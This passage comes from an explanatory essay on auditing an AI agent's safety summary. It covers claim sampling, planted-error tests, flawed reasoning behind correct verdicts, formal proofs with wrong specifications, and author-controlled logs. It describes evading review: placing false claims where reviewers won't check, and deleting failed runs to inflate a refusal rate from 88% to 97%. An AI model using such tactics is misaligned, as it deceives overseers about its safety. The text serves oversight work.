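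When the judges saw the same evidence again, 27 of the 30 results stayed the same, compared with only 11 of 22 when they saw different evidence. A reviewer can therefore be consistent and still depend heavily on which files they are shown, which is a good reason to record those files. Naik and colleagues revised their rules after seeing the first results and have not yet validated the levels.

### How many claims to check

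If three of the 40 claims are false and the reviewer checks n of them at random, the chance of missing all three is

(40 − n)/40 × (39 − n)/39 × (38 − n)/38.

With 10 checks, the chance of missing all three false claims is 30/40 × 29/39 × 28/38, or about 0.41, so the reviewer has a 59% chance of finding at least one. That chance rises to 88% with 20 checks and 95% with 25. But with 20 checks, the reviewer has only a 12% chance of finding all three. After finding one false claim, the reviewer should therefore check the rest of the summary instead of just having the author correct that claim.

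A clean sample is weaker evidence than it may seem. Even if nine of the 40 claims were false, 10 random checks would miss all nine about 5% of the time. This calculation assumes that the reviewer recognises every false claim they check, but in Irons and colleagues' experiment, people accepted 26% of wrong answers even when they had the full article. At that rate, if three of the 40 claims were false, the chance of finding at least one with 10 checks would drop from 59% to 47%.

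The reviewer can do better by checking the riskiest claims first, if they can identify them. Suppose they mark 15 of the 40 claims as risky, perhaps because these contain unusual numbers or cite long documents. The table shows the chance that 10 checks will find at least one of the three false claims.

| False claims among the 15 risky ones | 10 from all 40 | 10 from the risky 15 | 7 from the risky 15, 3 from the other 25 |
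|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 59% | 98% | 88% |
| 2 | 59% | 90% | 77% |
| 1 | 59% | 67% | 59% |
| 0 | 59% | 0% | 33% |

Checking only claims in the risky group helps if the group contains even one of the false claims, but catches none of them if it doesn't. An AI system's confidence can be a useful guide to risk, as it was in Google DeepMind's test with fact-checkers. But an author who knows how the reviewer picks claims can put a false one where the reviewer won't check. Checking a few claims at random guards against this, though it makes the review somewhat less effective when the risk ranking is good.

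Risk also depends on how much harm a false claim would do. A wrong date may be more likely than a wrong statement about the filter, but the statement about the filter is still worth checking.

### Testing the reviewers

A company can test its reviewers with claims whose truth it already knows. It needs four versions of the same claim to separate the effect of wording from the effect of truth. In this example, the log contains 485 refusals.

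| | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | The agent refused 485 of 500 dangerous requests. | The agent refused 495 of 500 dangerous requests. |
| Formal | The evaluation comprised 500 dangerous requests, of which the agent declined 485. | The evaluation comprised 500 dangerous requests, of which the agent declined 495. |

Each reviewer should see only one version, chosen at random, because seeing two would reveal what had changed. The test needs many reviewers. When about half of reviewers approve and 100 people see each version, the difference between the two approval rates has a standard error of about 7 percentage points, so an observed difference of 10 points could easily be due to chance. With 400 people per version, the standard error falls to about 3.5 points.

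If testers edit only the false claims, reviewers may also learn to score well by rejecting anything that looks edited. Amster and colleagues dealt with this by rewriting correct specifications without changing their meaning. These rewrites make up 1,029 of the 1,854 correct items in their test. For two of the four formal languages, a computer proved that each rewrite was equivalent to the original. Nobody can prove this for ordinary prose, so people who don't know the purpose of the test should confirm that the plain and formal versions mean the same thing.

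Staff can plant errors to test the review under normal working conditions. Suppose they add five false claims to a summary, and the reviewer finds four of them along with six real errors. If the reviewer also catches 80% of real errors, the summary had about 6 ÷ 0.8 = 7.5 of them, so one or two remain.

Five planted errors are too few for a reliable estimate. A reviewer who catches only half of all errors has a 19% chance of finding at least four of five, but a less than 1% chance of finding at least 16 of 20. Planted errors may also be easier to spot than real ones, since changing a number is simpler than imitating a subtle misreading. Staff have to keep a list of the planted errors and remove them all before anyone relies on the summary.

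### Right verdicts for wrong reasons

A reviewer can reject a false claim without knowing what is wrong with it. In *FindTheFlaws*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) therefore score the verdict and the reason separately. They collected correct and flawed solutions in medicine, mathematics, science, programming, law and Lojban, and had experts validate most of the material or describe the errors. A judge first decides whether a solution is correct, then names the error if there is one. Another AI model compares the judge's explanation with the expert's.

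In one programming test, the judge reads a program and an argument about whether the program works, then has to assess the argument. In the hardest version, every argument has the right conclusion about the program but doesn't identify its actual errors.

| Material | Verdict, best model | Verdict, experts | Named the error, best model | Named the error, experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical answers | 0.94 | 0.55 | 80% | 34% |
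| Arguments about programs | 0.97 | 0.89 | 77% | 60% |
| Arguments with the right conclusion and faulty reasoning | Not scored | Not scored | 40% | 26% |

The verdict scores are F1 scores, so they cannot be compared directly with the percentages. Comparing models shows more clearly that giving a verdict and naming the error are different skills. On graduate-level science questions, GPT-4o gave verdicts about as well as Claude Opus 4 and o3-mini but was worse at naming the error.

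These models date from 2024 and 2025. A single clinician provided the medical comparison. On the hardest programming test, experts often disagreed about what the error was, so ambiguous material may explain some of the low scores. The confidence interval printed beside the 40% figure is 74% to 87%, which must be a misprint.

A reviewer who reaches the right verdict for the wrong reason may get the next case wrong. Suppose a reviewer rejects a treatment plan because it is badly organised, when the problem is a dose ten times too high. The reviewer would probably accept a tidy plan with the same dose. The AI judges that matched one dataset's labels by preferring plain formatting had the same weakness.

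The mix of right and wrong items in a test can also hide the problem. Of the 222 medical solutions in *FindTheFlaws*, 160 are flawed, so a judge that rejected every solution would be right 72% of the time without finding any errors. A company that plants errors to test reviewers should count an error as caught only if the reviewer says what is wrong.

### Machine-checked proofs

Reviewers need to rely on wording least when a computer checks a proof. The author writes a statement and its proof in a formal language such as Lean or Rocq, and a small program called the kernel checks that every step follows from the ones before it. The reviewer doesn't have to read the proof or trust whoever wrote it, but must still check that the formal statement means what people think it means.

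For a famous theorem, that can be easy. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes how Claude took 11 days to write the first complete computer-checked proof, which ran to 13 million lines of Lean. The theorem is one sentence long: no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles's original proof was 129 pages long, and experts needed months to verify it.

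Statements about software take more interpretation. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) presented proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries, produced with Theorem. The two organisations started from existing fuzz tests, which feed a program many unusual inputs to see whether it crashes. They restated what each test checks for as a formal property, Claude wrote the proofs, and Rocq's kernel checked them.

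EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) lists the conditions under which the proofs hold. The proofs show that 239 test programs built from the libraries exit normally on every input under 64 MB, with no crash, memory error or failed internal check. They assume that each program is single-threaded and runs in a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor running Linux with a fixed amount of memory. They don't rule out other bugs in the libraries.

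This is a much stronger result than testing could give, because it covers every input up to the size limit. But if the safety summary in the example said Claude had "proved 123 libraries secure", the reviewer should mark the claim as contradicted by its source. A program can run without crashing and still show one customer's records to another. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) notes that automated tools rarely detect such bugs, because the bugs break rules that developers never wrote down.

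A program that exits immediately without reading its input would also satisfy the no-crash property. Claude patched bugs in some libraries before proving them safe, so someone still has to check that the patched versions work as intended.

### When the proof is right and the statement is wrong

Amster and colleagues illustrate the problem with a request to sort a list. The specification requires the output to be in increasing order but doesn't require it to contain the same items as the input, so a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it.

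A specification can also require almost nothing of the program. Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, reproduced an existing system in which a language model writes programs in Dafny, a language with a built-in proof checker. On a standard set of problems, the checker accepted 99.1% of the samples. Of these, 94.7% had no statement of what the result should be, and only 1.9% tied the result to a definition in the specification.

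Vempaty and colleagues caution that this is a check of structure, so a sample can fail it and still be meaningful. Their own system requires the tie, but on two sets of problems, 11% and 15% of the programs that met the requirement still failed hidden tests. For instance, a program meant to find the largest number in a list could give the wrong answer and still meet the requirement if its specification required only that the answer be zero or more.

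Translation into a formal language can remove the error a reviewer is looking for. *LeanSide* (2026) translates students' mathematical reasoning into Lean. Experts judged the translation unfaithful to the student's meaning for 18 of 1,038 correct steps (2%) and 22 of 117 incorrect ones (about 19%). In 12 cases, the system corrected a small student mistake that had stopped the Lean version from compiling, despite instructions to preserve the student's meaning. A proof of the corrected step would give no reason to trust the student's original step.

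A literal translation can also be wrong. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) gives the example "Every continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum". The empty set is compact but has no point where a maximum could occur, so the paper counts a translation as faithful only if it adds that the set isn't empty, which mathematicians usually take for granted.

Software in use may have the same problem. Symbolic Software's *Cryspen Series* (2026) alleges that a formal specification for encryption software from the company Cryspen computed a different function from the official standard. The developers had set the proof checker to assume that the program matched the specification, so it never found the difference. A status page still listed that part as verified. This is one side of a public dispute, and Cryspen has published a response.

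A reviewer therefore has to read the statement, the definitions it uses and any steps the checker was told to assume. That is far less work than reading the proof, but it can still be a lot. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo et al., 2026) describes AI-written proofs about the code of Signal, the messaging app. About 6.5 million lines of proof depend on roughly 26,000 lines of specifications and descriptions of the processor. People have to trust only those 26,000 lines, or 0.4% of the total, but reading them at ten seconds a line would take about 72 hours.

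Good presentation can help with this reading. When the company Succinct used Claude to verify the mathematics behind one of its systems, a mistake in the trusted part weakened one of the theorems. Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* reports that the team found most of the problems only after building a tool to help people audit the work. Trying to write the proof can also help. In *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (2026), Claude's attempts sometimes exposed faults in specifications that an automated equivalence check had missed. But no program can fully confirm that a specification matches what the user wanted, because only the user knows that, as *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026) points out.

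### Forecasts, values and evidence the author controls

If the safety summary predicts a 1% chance of a serious incident in the next year, the reviewer can check the data behind the forecast but not the forecast itself. A track record becomes informative only slowly. Suppose a company has made 100 separate forecasts of 1%, which together predict about one incident, and the true risk was 3% each time. There would still be a 19% chance of seeing no more than one incident.

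A reviewer who accepts only forecasts with a clear argument may get less accurate ones. The extended version of *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) describes an AI system asked for the most likely next word in a document. The system may have picked up many faint patterns that point to the right word but be unable to explain them. If a judge rewards the best-supported answer, the system does better by choosing a word that is easier to defend. Forecasts that rest on similar patterns could have the same problem.

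The summary's closing argument, that the remaining risk is acceptable, depends on values. The reviewer can check how large the risk is, who would bear it and what the company left out. But people who agree on those facts can still disagree about whether to release the agent, and no source will settle that question. The reviewer should pass it to the executives separately from the 40 claims, so that a long list of supported facts doesn't seem to answer it.

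Evidence that the author controls is harder to deal with because it can look complete. Suppose the company actually ran 700 dangerous requests, and the agent refused 615 of them, or 88%. Someone then deleted 200 of the runs, including 70 of the agent's 85 failures. The remaining log contains 485 refusals in 500 runs, or 97%, which matches the summary. Checking all 40 claims against the company's files would not reveal the deletion.

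The reviewer needs evidence that the author can't easily change. They could compare the number of logged runs with the computing provider's bills, repeat some of the tests, or get all the company's records before telling it which ones they will examine. If none of this is possible, they can report that the summary matches the log, but should mark the 97% refusal rate as undecided.
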